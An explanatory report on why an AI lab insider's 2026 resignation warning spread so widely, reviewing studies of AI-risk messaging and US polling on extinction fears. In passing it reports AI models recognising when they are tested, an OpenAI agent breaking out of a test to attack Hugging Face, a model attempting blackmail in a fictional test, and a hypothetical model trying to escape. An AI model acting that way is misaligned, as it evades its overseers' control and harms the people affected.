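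In 1997, Lisa Anderson and Charles Holt produced cascades in a laboratory by having students take turns guessing which of two urns was in use. Students often went along with earlier guesses even when the ball they had drawn pointed to the other urn. In 2007, Jacob Goeree, Thomas Palfrey and two colleagues ran much longer sequences and found that most cascades eventually broke because some people insisted on following their own evidence. Such people are harder to notice on X. The political scientist Ian Bremmer replied to the original post that it was surprising to reach such a definitive conclusion "after six weeks on the job", though Coxon told Axios it was four months. Bremmer's reply had about 20,000 views in the copy that Osterhout embedded, roughly one for every 8,000 views of the original.

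In 1999, Timur Kuran and Cass Sunstein described the availability cascade, in which a claim spreads with the help of the availability heuristic and people's concern for their reputations. The heuristic lets repetition sway even people who pay no attention to who endorsed the claim. Concern for reputation may lead people to profess a belief because doubting it would make them look callous or foolish. Kuran and Sunstein thought that activists, whom they called availability entrepreneurs, often started cascades on purpose. They blamed cascades for some costly regulation, and gave the alarm over chemical waste at Love Canal, in New York State, as an example.

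The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called the Coxon episode a preference cascade, paddo reports. In a preference cascade, people reveal beliefs they already held because others have made it safe to speak. This may describe some lab employees well, but it doesn't describe members of the public who had never thought about extinction. It also doesn't fit the most senior people, whose beliefs were not much of a secret. Axios notes that Hinton had put the chance of extinction at 10% to 20%, and that Amodei had told Axios a year earlier that there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly".

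### Why this post and not the others

paddo attributes the reach of Coxon's post to endorsement by people who still worked at the labs. When earlier researchers resigned, their former colleagues mostly said nothing in public. Hubinger replied early enough to have made the difference. Coxon posted at about midnight UTC, and Stanciuc quoted Hubinger in an article published at 07:33, while most of the views came later. But most views would have come later whatever happened in the first few hours. X's hour-by-hour view counts for both posts would provide a better test, since growth should have sped up after Hubinger's reply if the reply mattered.

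Two other cases count somewhat against this explanation. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies, including Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed the July letter about slowing development, but it had far less impact than Coxon's thread, though it contained nothing as blunt as Hubinger's reply. Shumer's essay reached 72 million views even though Shumer had no colleagues at a leading lab to confirm it.

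At Interconnects, Lambert compares earlier warnings to matches struck on damp ground. He thinks the break-in by OpenAI's agents in July and AI's success on the Navier–Stokes problem in mathematics had made it easier for a warning to spread by September. If he is right, other AI warnings posted after July should also have travelled further than similar ones posted before it. Testing this would mean collecting every public departure, including obscure ones. For example, the Deep Dive mentions Gretchen Krueger, who called for more accountability when she left OpenAI, but Lichtenberg does not. Comparing only the departures people remember will make the reasons for success look clearer than they are.

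Lichtenberg puts more weight on the backlash against data centres. Polls and trackers showed American opinion turning against them in February and March 2026, and local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects in the first quarter of that year. By September, 64% of people in a Reuters/Ipsos survey thought building data centres rapidly was not a good thing, and 77% worried about higher electricity prices. Someone angry about an electricity bill may well be more willing to believe the worst of an AI company, but that is far from believing that AI could cause extinction. Researchers could check whether searches for Coxon's name were more common in states with more disputes over data centres, though those states might also differ in other ways.

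Others credit planning. Torres (2026), in *AI Safety, Explained*, describes an apparent "coordinated effort" to publicise the resignation. Lambert agrees that Coxon arranged the Journal story in advance and suspects that Coxon asked safety groups to share the thread. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, also appeared on Joe Rogan's popular podcast that day. Lambert considers this normal media practice, and paddo notes that Amodei's essay the same week also had a coordinated launch. Planning can explain how a post gets its first readers, but it doesn't explain 169 million views, because not everyone with a press contact gets that many.

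Chance probably played a large part. In 2006 Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts let more than 14,000 people listen to 48 unknown songs and download the ones they liked. Some participants were divided into eight groups and saw how often others in their group had downloaded each song, with the counts starting from zero. Hits were bigger in these groups than among people who saw no counts, and different songs became hits in different groups. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but for the rest almost any result was possible.

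Nobody can rerun September 2026 several times to see how often Coxon's thread would spread so widely. In 2016 Travis Martin, Watts and three colleagues used extensive data about Twitter posts and their authors to predict how widely the posts would spread, but their best models explained less than half of the variation. Lambert's strongest evidence for the role of chance is that nobody involved foresaw how far the thread would spread, including Coxon, who knew about the July break-in, the data-centre protests and the Journal story before posting.

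## Experiments on messages about AI risk

Whether people saw Coxon's thread depended on X's software and their own interests, so a poll comparing readers with everyone else would mix up the thread's effect with existing differences between the two groups. Researchers can avoid this by choosing a message and randomly assigning people to read it or not. The groups then differ only by chance in other ways, so a clear difference in their answers probably comes from the message. A few teams have done this with warnings about AI. Others have questioned the same people before and after a message, which is cheaper but leaves much more doubt about what caused any change.

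### Do warnings of extinction distract from present harms?

Some critics object to extinction warnings because they think people have limited attention for AI. They fear that a public frightened of a future catastrophe will neglect present harms, such as biased decisions and disinformation, and that this suits technology companies. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop talking about a future AI doomsday, writing that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive" (quoted in *Big bang, low bar*).

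Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this claim in three online experiments with 10,800 people recruited through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Some participants read five headlines, each with its opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read headlines about present harms or about benefits, and a control group read none. The researchers started with real headlines and had ChatGPT rewrite them in the style of the *New York Times* so that the tone would be much the same across groups.

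The first experiment, in February 2024, had 3,000 American participants. The second, in May, had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third, in June, had 4,800 Americans. Participants rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how great their impact would be. The table shows how much the extinction headlines changed the average rating compared with the control group.

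| What participants rated | Scale | Experiment 1 | Experiment 2 | Experiment 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing catastrophe | 1–10 | | | +0.31 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| AI's capability of causing present harms | 1–10 | | | +0.14 |
| Likelihood of present harms | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
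| Impact of present harms | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

Hoes and Gilardi registered 69 hypotheses in advance. If the headlines had no effect, three or four of those tests would still be significant at the usual 5% level by chance, so the researchers set a stricter standard. Only three effects in the table meet it: both increases on the five-point scale for catastrophe, and the 0.18 increase for present harms in the first experiment.

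The only sign that reading about catastrophe distracts people from present harms came in the second experiment, where people who had read about extinction thought present harms would matter less, a fall of 0.42. This result just missed the stricter standard, and the larger third experiment did not reproduce it. People who read about catastrophe therefore seem to have become more worried about it without worrying less about present harms. The increase was small, at 0.25 on a five-point scale (about 6% of its range) and about 3% of the range on the ten-point scale.

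In the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios*, Gilardi said that respondents were much more worried about present risks than about future catastrophes. That goes slightly further than the ratings support. In the third experiment, people thought present harms were more likely than catastrophe and AI more capable of causing them, but they expected the impact of each to be about equally large. Someone who is quite frightened of extinction can give those answers because they think it is improbable.

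The experiments also tested distraction only in individual readers. Newspapers have limited space and legislatures hold a limited number of hearings, so the topic of extinction could still displace other subjects there even if no reader became less concerned about them.

### Human language and frightening content

Insiders' stories about models usually describe them in human terms, as when Coxon said that models recognise when they are being tested. Critics of such language think it leads people to overestimate what AI can do. Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, gave people seven or eight pages of ordinary explanatory writing about either chatbots or the systems that recommend films and products. Half the participants read, for example, that nobody understands how models "think and make the decisions they do", while the other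 half read that nobody understands "the mechanisms behind them". Participants answered questions about AI before and after reading, and the comparison included the 718 who passed a reading test.

The researchers reported Bayes factors, which measure how many times better the data fit one hypothesis than another. Unlike an ordinary significance test, a Bayes factor can provide evidence that a change in wording made no difference. With the two technologies combined, the evidence favoured little or no effect on 12 of the 13 outcomes, including blame for harms, loss of control and AI's overall impact on society. The evidence on the remaining outcome was inconclusive.

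A fifth group of 97 people read excerpts from three articles about catastrophic risks, one of which compared AI's possible power with that of nuclear weapons. The researchers included this "Doomsday" group to check whether a single reading could change people's views. After reading, people were more pessimistic about AI's effect on society, with a Bayes factor of about 147,000 in favour of a real change. They also had less confidence in safety testing (Bayes factor 37). The result for loss of human control, the question closest to existential risk, was inconclusive.

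The finding on society's future is quite solid, because people answered the same question twice. The finding on safety testing is shakier. To avoid repetition, the researchers asked different questions about testing before and after the reading, always in the same order, so the second set may have drawn gloomier answers whatever people had read. The researchers could check this by comparing the Doomsday group's change with that of people who read the neutral articles, but their main test measured only the change within the Doomsday group.

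Frightening material thus changed people's general opinion of AI more clearly than their view of the danger it described. This fits the affect heuristic. It also suggests that when an insider says a model "wanted" to escape, the word "wanted" does little to persuade people, at least immediately.

### Messages people say would move them

In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) surveyed 1,063 Americans in October 2025, using maximum difference scaling to find out which warnings about AI would get people to act. They wrote 18 short messages, three each on jobs, children, mental health, inequality, weapons of mass destruction and existential risk. Each respondent saw four messages at a time and picked the ones that would make them most and least likely to act, for instance by signing a petition. Over 15 rounds, each respondent saw each message about three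 times, which let the researchers calculate a score for each one.

Messages about jobs ranked first and those about children second. Existential risk ranked last overall and worst or second worst in most groups, although people aged 18 to 24 ranked it fourth of the six. Messages about weapons of mass destruction did better than those about existential risk, even though both concern mass death. Perhaps people can picture a weapon more easily than a loss of control.

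One of the least popular messages was a one-sentence first-person story, "AI was a good therapist, until it made me doubt what's even real anymore." It lowered the average for the whole mental health theme. A single message is little evidence against stories, especially one with no named speaker and almost no events, but it shows that personal testimony can be unpopular.

This method ranks messages against each other, so some theme has to come last even if all of them work. Nobody in the survey read only the extinction messages, and the researchers did not measure whether any message changed a belief. Respondents were also predicting their own behaviour, which people are not especially good at. Trippenbach and colleagues say openly that they want a public movement that will press governments to regulate AI, and they argue that everyday worries are the way to build one. The survey supports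 their advice about which subject to lead with, but it gives much weaker support to their larger claim that extinction warnings cannot mobilise people. They argue that these warnings fail because people are reluctant to think about death and have a poor grasp of exponential growth, but acknowledge that nobody has directly tested these explanations on AI warnings.

A year later, a message-testing firm recommended that messages still mention extinction, but only at the end. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups held in July and August 2026, separately for conservative and liberal men and women. In a dial test, people turn a dial to show how they feel as they listen to a message. The firm thought the most effective argument for safety rules began with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, moved on to the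 OpenAI model that broke out of its test and attacked Hugging Face, and only then raised future catastrophes. Telling the story about the model first makes the catastrophe seem like the next step after something that has already happened. Focus groups are small and Engagious did not assign people at random, so this is a plausible suggestion from experienced practitioners, not a measured effect.

Even a well-measured change in opinion may be a poor predictor of what people will do. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) had chatbots try to persuade 14,779 people on various subjects. The chatbots changed attitudes and also got more people to sign real petitions and give money to charity. But the researchers found no sign that the conversations with the largest effects on attitudes also had the largest effects on behaviour.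 If warnings about AI work the same way, a message that raises someone's estimate of the danger may not be the one that gets them to sign a petition.

### Asking the same people twice

*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how audience members answered the same questions at the beginning and end of an event at Harvard on 11 March 2026. Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could kill everyone, spoke for 13 minutes about his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, a physics teacher at the university, who raised counterarguments, and took questions. About 180 people came, and 89 of them answered the questions both times.

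Attendees estimated the probability that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly permanent loss of power, if companies went ahead largely unimpeded. They chose from seven ranges, such as 40–60%. The mean, calculated from the midpoints of the chosen ranges, rose from 50.5% to 56.9%.

| Prior familiarity with the arguments | People | Estimate rose | Estimate fell | Average change (points) |
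|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 |
| Everyone (including one person with none) | 89 | 33% | 7% | +6 |

Most people did not change their answer. Of the 35 who did, 29 raised it and 6 lowered it. Kestin and Soares calculate that this split is 3,734 times more probable if each change had a 29-in-35 chance of being a rise than if rises and falls were equally likely. So the increase was almost certainly not random wavering, but the calculation can't show what caused it.

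The study had no control group, so its results have several possible explanations. The talk may have persuaded people, or they may have felt some pressure to agree with a speaker they had just listened to for an hour. Those who stayed and filled in the second survey may also have liked the event more than those who didn't. Kestin and Soares could easily have reduced one problem by picking half the audience at random to answer before the talk and the other half to answer afterwards. Nobody would then have been tempted to adjust an earlier answer, though people leaving early could still have biased the results.

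The averages also exaggerate some small changes and miss some larger ones. A move from 59% to 61% crossed into a higher range and counted as a 20-point rise, while a move from 41% to 59% stayed within one range and counted as no change.

Self-selection is a separate problem that a control group wouldn't fix. People who attend an evening talk with that title are unusual. Before Soares spoke, their median estimate was 50%, compared with 5% among AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023. Such an audience might be easier to persuade than the general public because it already takes the subject seriously, or harder because many members had presumably heard the arguments. The study doesn't show which, so the 6 points shouldn't be applied to anyone else.

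The pattern by familiarity is more interesting than the average. All the groups started with similar estimates, so the experts' estimates did not hold steady just because they were already at the top of the scale. But there were only ten experts, two of whom lowered their estimates, and people rated their prior familiarity after the event. Some may have decided they had known very little because the talk had just impressed them.

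The Existential Risk Observatory, a non-profit that tries to raise awareness of such dangers, used a similar method in April 2023. It showed 350 Americans one of seven news items, with 50 people per item, and asked them before and after to estimate the chance that AI would cause human extinction within a century. Average estimates rose for every item. The largest increase, 11 points, followed an essay in *Time* in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a veteran campaigner on AI risk, called for shutting AI development down. A Fox News article about Hinton raised estimates by only about 4 points, even though he was the insider of the two and still worked at Google at the time.

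This is poor evidence that insiders persuade less. The items differed in length, argument and outlet, and over 80% of participants had some trust in *Time*, compared with 55% for the Fox article. Hinton also gave a judgement ("not inconceivable") rather than describing an event. With 50 people per item, a few extreme answers could move an average by several points.

The observatory also asked people to name three events that could cause human extinction, both before and after they read or watched something about AI. Between about 30% and 52% of participants, depending on the item, gave AI more prominence the second time. Some had probably just been reminded that AI was a possible answer. Wilson ran a pilot study with a similar weakness, in which 52% of people said that a three-minute article on superintelligence had made them moderately or much more concerned. Asking people how much an article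 has changed them encourages them to report a change.

### Bringing a distant danger closer

People in the German survey by Brauner and colleagues felt little personal danger from an AI catastrophe. A story might change that by helping them imagine one happening to them. *The As-If Machine* (Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes an AI system built for this purpose. It asks about a person's life, invents the start of a story in which some policy goes wrong for them, and suggests phrases as they write the rest.

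The experiments were about cuts to science funding and cyberattacks against satellites, not AI risk. In the science experiment, with 1,007 people, one group spent about six minutes using a system to write about waiting 14 months to see a medical specialist because of funding cuts. A second group read a ready-made story about a girl cured of cancer by a new treatment, and a third used the same system to write about something irrelevant, such as meeting a celebrity. The satellite experiment, with 894 people, had the same three groups.

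| Compared with | Outcome | Science funding | Satellite security |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ready-made story | How close the issue felt | +0.36 | +0.38 |
| Ready-made story | Policy attitudes | +0.16 | +0.54 |
| Writing on another topic | How close the issue felt | +0.80 | +0.90 |
| Writing on another topic | Policy attitudes | +0.10 (not significant) | +0.67 |

The figures are in standard deviations, a measure of how widely people's answers are spread. An effect of 0.5 would put the average person in one group ahead of about 69% of the other. The system made both issues feel closer by almost the same amount, but it had a much larger effect on policy attitudes about satellites than about science. Ashkinaze and colleagues think this is partly because satellite security divides people less. They also increased the number of questions measuring attitudes from two to seven between the experiments,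 so the results aren't strictly comparable.

As at Harvard, people who knew less about the subject tended to change their views more. In the science experiment, the system had essentially no effect on the attitudes of people already familiar with the issue. Extinction by AI is probably still unfamiliar to much of the public, which would make it more like satellites, but Coxon's thread has made it more familiar.

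A climate study, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (2026), gives reason for more caution. Participants received letters written as if from 2050, some of them personalised. The letters increased readers' empathy for people living then but had no detectable effect on support for climate policy or on donations. Feeling closer to a danger does not reliably make people want to act on it. Neither study had participants hear from an actual witness.

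### The experiment nobody has run

None of these studies gave some people an insider's anecdote and others systematic evidence for the same claim, and no published experiment appears to have done so. The nearest is a survey of AI experts by Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* Field emailed 1,090 people who worked on or had published about machine learning, and 111 took part. Each read one of four texts, assigned at random, and rated nine statements before and after, such as "AGI is too far away to be worth worrying about". (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, meant AI better at scientific research than the best human scientists.)

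Field compared four texts. One came from *Situational Awareness*, a vivid essay about the near future by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Another was by Stuart Russell, an eminent academic who co-wrote a leading AI textbook. The third was Bill Joy's older warning about technology, and the fourth, included for comparison, was a magazine article that did not mention extinction. Readers became slightly more concerned on average, but Field found no significant differences between the texts. One participant complained of "no evidence, just the usual dramatic narrativization of events".

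The survey could easily have missed a real difference, because only 87 people reached the final part, or about 22 per text. Comparing only the final answers of two groups that size would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it were about a full point on the five-point scale. Comparing each person's final answers with their earlier ones helps, but probably not enough to detect the small effects that larger studies have found. Aschenbrenner was a recent insider, but his essay is mainly a forecast, and none of the other texts presented a statistic for the same claim.

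A better experiment would vary the type of evidence and the speaker separately. Suppose a company runs the same test on a model 1,000 times and the model tries to escape in 200 runs. A story could describe one of those attempts in detail, and a statistic could give the count. Either could come from an engineer who ran the test or a journalist who had seen the logs. Four groups would each read one of these true versions, and a fifth would read about something unrelated.

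Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the messages raised people's estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe by these amounts, compared with the fifth group:

| | Journalist | Engineer |
|---|---|---|
| Statistic | 4 points | 5 points |
| Story | 3 points | 8 points |

The story does 1 point worse than the statistic when the journalist tells it and 3 points better when the engineer does. Having an insider as the messenger therefore helps the story 4 points more than it helps the statistic. Researchers who used only engineers as messengers would wrongly conclude that stories beat statistics in general, and those who used only journalists would conclude the opposite.

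If estimates typically vary by about 25 points from one person to another, a study needs around 610 people in each of two groups for an 80% chance of detecting that 4-point difference. Detecting a 4-point difference between two gaps takes about 1,225 per group, because that calculation depends on four uncertain averages instead of two. With five groups, the total is about 6,100. Researchers would have to recruit around 9,200 to allow for a third not returning for a follow-up. That is less than Hoes and Gilardi's combined sample, so cost is unlikely to be the main reason nobody has run such a study.

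The researchers should question people right after they see the message and again about four weeks later, without showing it again. If stories have an advantage because people remember them better, as the work of Graeber and colleagues suggests, the story should do better relative to the statistic in the second round. If people forget who told them something, as Hovland and Weiss found, the engineer's advantage should shrink. These effects could cancel out, so in the second round the researchers should also ask what people remember about the speaker and the content.

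Each participant should estimate the chance of catastrophe, rank AI against other public problems, and be able to sign a real petition or donate some of their payment. A separate group could see the messages among other posts, as on X, so that researchers could record which ones people stopped to read. The experiment would also need several stories and several statistics, because one unusually good story could otherwise determine the result.

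This experiment would have been easier to run before September 2026. Many participants will already have heard about Coxon, so it would now measure the effect of hearing one more story.

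## What the polls show before and after famous warnings

Pollsters can't choose who hears a warning, but they survey the general public, and they were asking about AI before any of the best-known insiders resigned. A single poll taken after a famous warning can't show whether opinion changed. To measure a change, a pollster has to ask the same question again in the same words, and few have done so for AI. According to Our World in Data's *Are Americans worried about AI taking their jobs?*, most surveys give only a snapshot, and comparable figures over many years are rare.

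### Three years of one question about extinction

The most useful series comes from the polling firm YouGov, which asks Americans how concerned they are "about the possibility that AI will cause the end of the human race". In YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI…* (2023), which polled 20,810 adults that April, 19% were very concerned and 27% somewhat concerned, a total of 46%. When YouGov asked again in November 2023, the total was 43%. It was 36% a year later, according to MarketingProfs' *How Concerned Are Americans About AI?* YouGov (2025) reported 37% in March 2025 and 43% in June, and YouGov (2026) found 45% in a poll that ended on 2 April. The later polls had about 1,100 people each.

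| When people answered | Very or somewhat concerned | Famous warnings since the previous poll |
|---|---|---|
| April 2023 | 46% | |
| November 2023 | 43% | Hinton leaves Google |
| November–December 2024 | 36% | Leike resigns from OpenAI |
| March 2025 | 37% | |
| June 2025 | 43% | |
| March–April 2026 | 45% | Sharma resigns from Anthropic; Shumer's essay |

The 2026 poll had a margin of error of 3.8 points, which means that the true figure should lie within 3.8 points of the reported one about 19 times out of 20. A change between two polls has a wider margin because both polls can be off. If both have a 3.8-point margin, the margin for the change is √(3.8² + 3.8²), or about 5.4 points.

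By that standard, none of the three earlier resignations was followed by a clear rise in concern. Concern was slightly lower after Hinton left Google and much lower after Leike left OpenAI. It was 2 points higher after Sharma's letter and Shumer's essay, well within the margin. The one rise that just exceeds the margin, from 37% to 43%, came in the spring of 2025, when there was no similarly famous resignation. In May 2025 Anthropic did report that Claude Opus 4 had tried to blackmail an engineer in a test with a fictional scenario. That might have contributed, but Americans were turning against AI more generally at the time. The share who expected it to have a negative effect on society had already risen from 34% in December 2024 to 40% in March, and it reached 47% in June.

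Concern rose by 9 points between late 2024 and the spring of 2026, but it was no higher at the end of that period than in April 2023, despite three years of insiders' warnings. Concern may already have been elevated in April 2023, since a widely publicised open letter had called for a six-month pause in AI development less than two weeks before. Still, if warnings had a lasting effect that built up over time, the later figures should be higher than that one.

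### Everyday worry

Pew Research Center, an American research organisation, asks whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or both equally. The share who were more concerned than excited rose from 38% in December 2022 to 52% in August 2023, and has since been 51%, 50% and, in June 2026, 52%. McClain and Park (2026), in *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, measure the rise from 37% in 2021, but the question was longer that year (Pew Research Center, *American Trends Panel Wave 195*, 2026). Starting from 2022 is therefore safer, and it changes the size of the rise by only one percentage point.

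Worry rose 14 points in less than eight months, the only time a big rise coincided with a famous insider's warning. Hinton left Google during those months, but ChatGPT had also come out two weeks before the December poll, and millions of people were trying it for the first time. The Pew question can't separate these causes. Concern about extinction did not rise after Hinton left, which is evidence against his warning having caused much of the increase in worry.

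The overall share of adults who are more concerned than excited about AI has been flat since 2023, but the trend differs by age. Among adults under 30, the share rose from 42% in 2023 to 55% in 2026, while among those aged 50 to 64 it fell from 59% to 47%. Both groups had access to the same warnings. The share of young adults who expect AI to reduce the number of jobs rose from 61% in 2024 to 73% in 2026, so they may be thinking more about work.

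Gallup found a dip and recovery like the one in YouGov's series. According to Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026), 40% of respondents thought AI did more harm than good in 2023, 31% in 2025 and 39% in 2026. Among adults under 30, the figure rose from 27% in 2024 to 47% in 2026.

Neither Pew nor Gallup mentions catastrophe in these questions, so someone who came to fear extinction after reading Leike's letter could truthfully have given the same answer as before.

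### Liberals and conservatives part ways

In 2023, 42% of American liberals and 45% of conservatives were worried that AI would end humanity. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*, from September 2026, puts liberals at 61% and conservatives at 44%. Figures for subgroups are less reliable than national ones, but the 19-point rise among liberals exceeds the roughly 10 points that chance alone could plausibly produce, even if each poll had only 300 liberals.

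Coxon's resignation could have contributed to that rise only if the interviews came after it, and their timing is uncertain. YouGov numbers its articles roughly in order, and this one falls between an article on a poll from the end of August and *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI*, which responded to the warnings of Coxon's week. YouGov therefore probably did most of the interviews shortly before the thread appeared on 8 September or within days of it.

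If about a quarter of Americans are liberals, a 19-point rise among them would add nearly 5 points to the national figure. Yet in the spring of 2026 the national figure was a point lower than in April 2023. So either much of the liberal rise came after the spring, or moderates and conservatives had become less worried and offset it. If it came after the spring, the summer's break-ins by AI models are at least as plausible a cause as Coxon.

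Democrats were already more worried than Republicans by March, when a Quinnipiac University poll found that 49% of Democrats and 28% of Republicans were very concerned about AI. The parties differed mostly in how concerned they were, since 89% of Democrats and 78% of Republicans were at least somewhat concerned. In a poll of 18–21 September, 53% of Democrats, 45% of independents and 29% of Republicans called the risks of AI very serious, according to YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026).

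In October 2025, by contrast, the research group Clearer Thinking found that political alignment had no significant effect on Americans' overall concern about AI. Its statistical model, which included politics and demographics, explained only 8% of the differences in concern between people. The study averaged 16 worries, from inequality to the suffering of AI systems, so the average could easily have hidden a partisan split over one of them. The parties may also have moved apart since then.

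Conservatives could read the same resignation letters as liberals, so the letters alone can't explain why only liberals became more worried. Liberals may have been more willing to believe the letters, perhaps because they associate the AI industry with the Trump administration. Testing this guess would mean asking people why they changed their minds.

### September 2026

Several pollsters questioned Americans in the weeks after Coxon's thread. Two of them repeated an earlier question.

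Reuters and the polling firm Ipsos finished a four-day poll on 20 September. Reuters' *Americans grow wary as AI anxiety hits new high* (2026) reports that 39% of respondents thought AI was having a negative impact on society, up from 36% a month earlier. That was the highest figure since Reuters and Ipsos began asking in March.

The September poll had 1,277 respondents. If August's poll was the same size, sampling theory gives the uncertainty in the change as follows:

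- For August, 0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 1,277 = 0.000180.
- For September, 0.39 × 0.61 ÷ 1,277 = 0.000186.
- The square root of their sum is 0.0192, or about 1.9 points. This is the standard error, the typical size of the gap that chance alone would produce.
- The margin of error is 1.96 times that, or about 3.8 points.

The "new high" may be real, but this poll can't establish it, because the 3-point change is smaller than the 3.8-point margin of error for the change. The true change could plausibly be anything from a fall of almost 1 point to a rise of almost 7. If opinion had not changed at all, two polls of this size would differ by 3 points or more about 12% of the time. The real margin is probably a little wider, because pollsters weight answers to match the population, which adds some uncertainty. Each poll would need around 4,100 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point change.

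In Quinnipiac University polls, the share of Americans who expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose from 44% in April 2025 to 55% in March 2026. The poll reported on 30 September put it at 53%. Each poll has a margin of error of about 3 points, so this is no clear change from March.

The same release led with the far more striking finding that 73% were very or somewhat concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. Quinnipiac had published no such figure in March. This is a common problem with polls after a famous event. Pollsters write new questions because a subject is in the news, so the answers that make headlines often have no earlier results to compare them with.

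Other autumn polls also found a worried public, though none of these figures shows a change by itself. Common Dreams' *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (2026) reports that 63% of Americans in a Politico poll feared that AI could end humanity. The Express Tribune's *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (2026), apparently describing the same poll, reports that about two-thirds saw at least a moderate risk, which is milder than fear. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) reports that most Americans also worry that AI models will act on their own to harm people. In October, the Associated Press and the research organisation NORC found that 64% thought AI was developing too fast, according to Bull's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026).

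People were also open to slowing AI down. Reuters reported that 55% thought slower development would be a good thing and 13% a bad thing. CBS News found that Americans wanted to slow development without stopping it. When Quinnipiac offered four options on pace, 47% chose slowing down and 30% chose to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety. The second option is fairly close to what Coxon wanted, but nobody knows how many people held that view in August.

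### "Likely", "concerned", "could"

Depending on the question, the share of Americans who worry about AI ending humanity is anywhere from about a quarter to nearly three-quarters.

| What people agreed with | Share | When |
|---|---|---|
| Human extinction because of AI is likely | 27% | May–June 2026 |
| They are concerned that "a technology" will end the human race | 41% | March 2026 |
| AI is at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity | 44% | 2023 |
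| They are concerned that AI will end the human race | 45% | March–April 2026 |
| There is at least a moderate risk that AI will destroy humanity | 63% | September 2026 |
| They are concerned that future AI could threaten human survival | 73% | September 2026 |

Some of the difference between the top and bottom rows may reflect a change in opinion after the summer. Some may come from the samples, since the 27% is for registered voters and most of the other figures are for all adults. But the polls that found 27% and 45% were taken only two months apart, both before the break-in at Hugging Face, so most of that gap is probably due to wording.

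Someone who accepts Hubinger's figure and puts the chance of extinction at 10% should answer no when asked whether extinction is likely. The same person would surely say yes when asked whether they are concerned, and would agree that AI could threaten human survival. Polls can therefore record the same belief as calm or alarm, depending on the question. In Britain, YouGov's *Do you think the possibility of artificial intelligence (AI) ending all human…* (2026) asked two days after the thread whether this was a "realistic or unrealistic prospect", and this person could reasonably give either answer.

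The word "concerned" is ambiguous in another way. People may use it to report how likely they think something is or how terrible it would be, and human extinction would be terrible however unlikely it is. A rise in concern is therefore hard to interpret as a rise in belief. A warning like Coxon's could make people feel worse about extinction without changing how likely they think it is.

Even people who answer "likely" may mean less by it than the word suggests. The 44% comes from a YouGov survey that asked about nine possible causes of human extinction. The top three were nuclear weapons, which 70% called at least somewhat likely to wipe out humanity, world war (67%) and an act of God (62%). A quarter said the same of an alien invasion. When YouGov (2025) asked people in August 2025 to choose the three most likely causes of extinction, they most often chose nuclear war (55%), climate change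 (34%) and a pandemic (26%).

The row about "a technology" comes from a YouGov poll about technology in general. Slightly fewer people worried about technology ending the human race (41%) than about AI doing so (45%). AI is a technology, so the first figure should be at least as high as the second. The 4-point gap could be chance, but it could also mean that a named danger is easier to picture, as in Tversky and Kahneman's forecasting experiment.

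A poll's answer choices affect its results as much as its wording does. In 2026, 39% of Americans told Gallup that AI does more harm than good, while 55% gave Quinnipiac a very similar answer in March. Gallup let people say that AI does equal amounts of harm and good, and 52% did, but Quinnipiac asked them to choose one or the other. Quinnipiac also asked about daily life, whereas Gallup asked about society.

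### Believing it without making it a priority

Many people think AI could destroy humanity but still put other problems first. In a poll of 3,008 registered voters conducted for the magazine The Argument between 29 May and 3 June 2026, 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct, but only 6% named AI as one of their two most important issues (Jain, 2026, *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care*).

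The 25% in the title are voters who think extinction likely but don't rank AI among their top two issues. Since 27% of voters think extinction likely, about 2% hold that view and also rank AI in their top two. In all, 6% of voters rank AI that high, so about 4% do so without thinking extinction likely. The figures are rounded, so these proportions are rough, but most voters who prioritize AI seem to do so for other reasons, such as jobs or electricity prices.

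"Don't care" is a harsh description of the 25%. A voter who can name only two issues may care a good deal about AI and still choose the cost of living and health care. As Jain describes it, the poll's question about extinction also gave no time frame, and someone who expects a catastrophe in a century may worry more about this year's rent. Some voters may also think politicians can't do anything about the risk.

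People rank the dangers of AI itself in a similar way. In the spring of 2026, YouGov found that 63% of Americans were very concerned about misleading deepfakes, 45% about AI replacing jobs, and 18% about the end of the human race. In a Quinnipiac poll in September, after Coxon's warning, 52% said they worried more about people using AI to harm humanity, and 33% said they worried more about AI agents doing so on their own.

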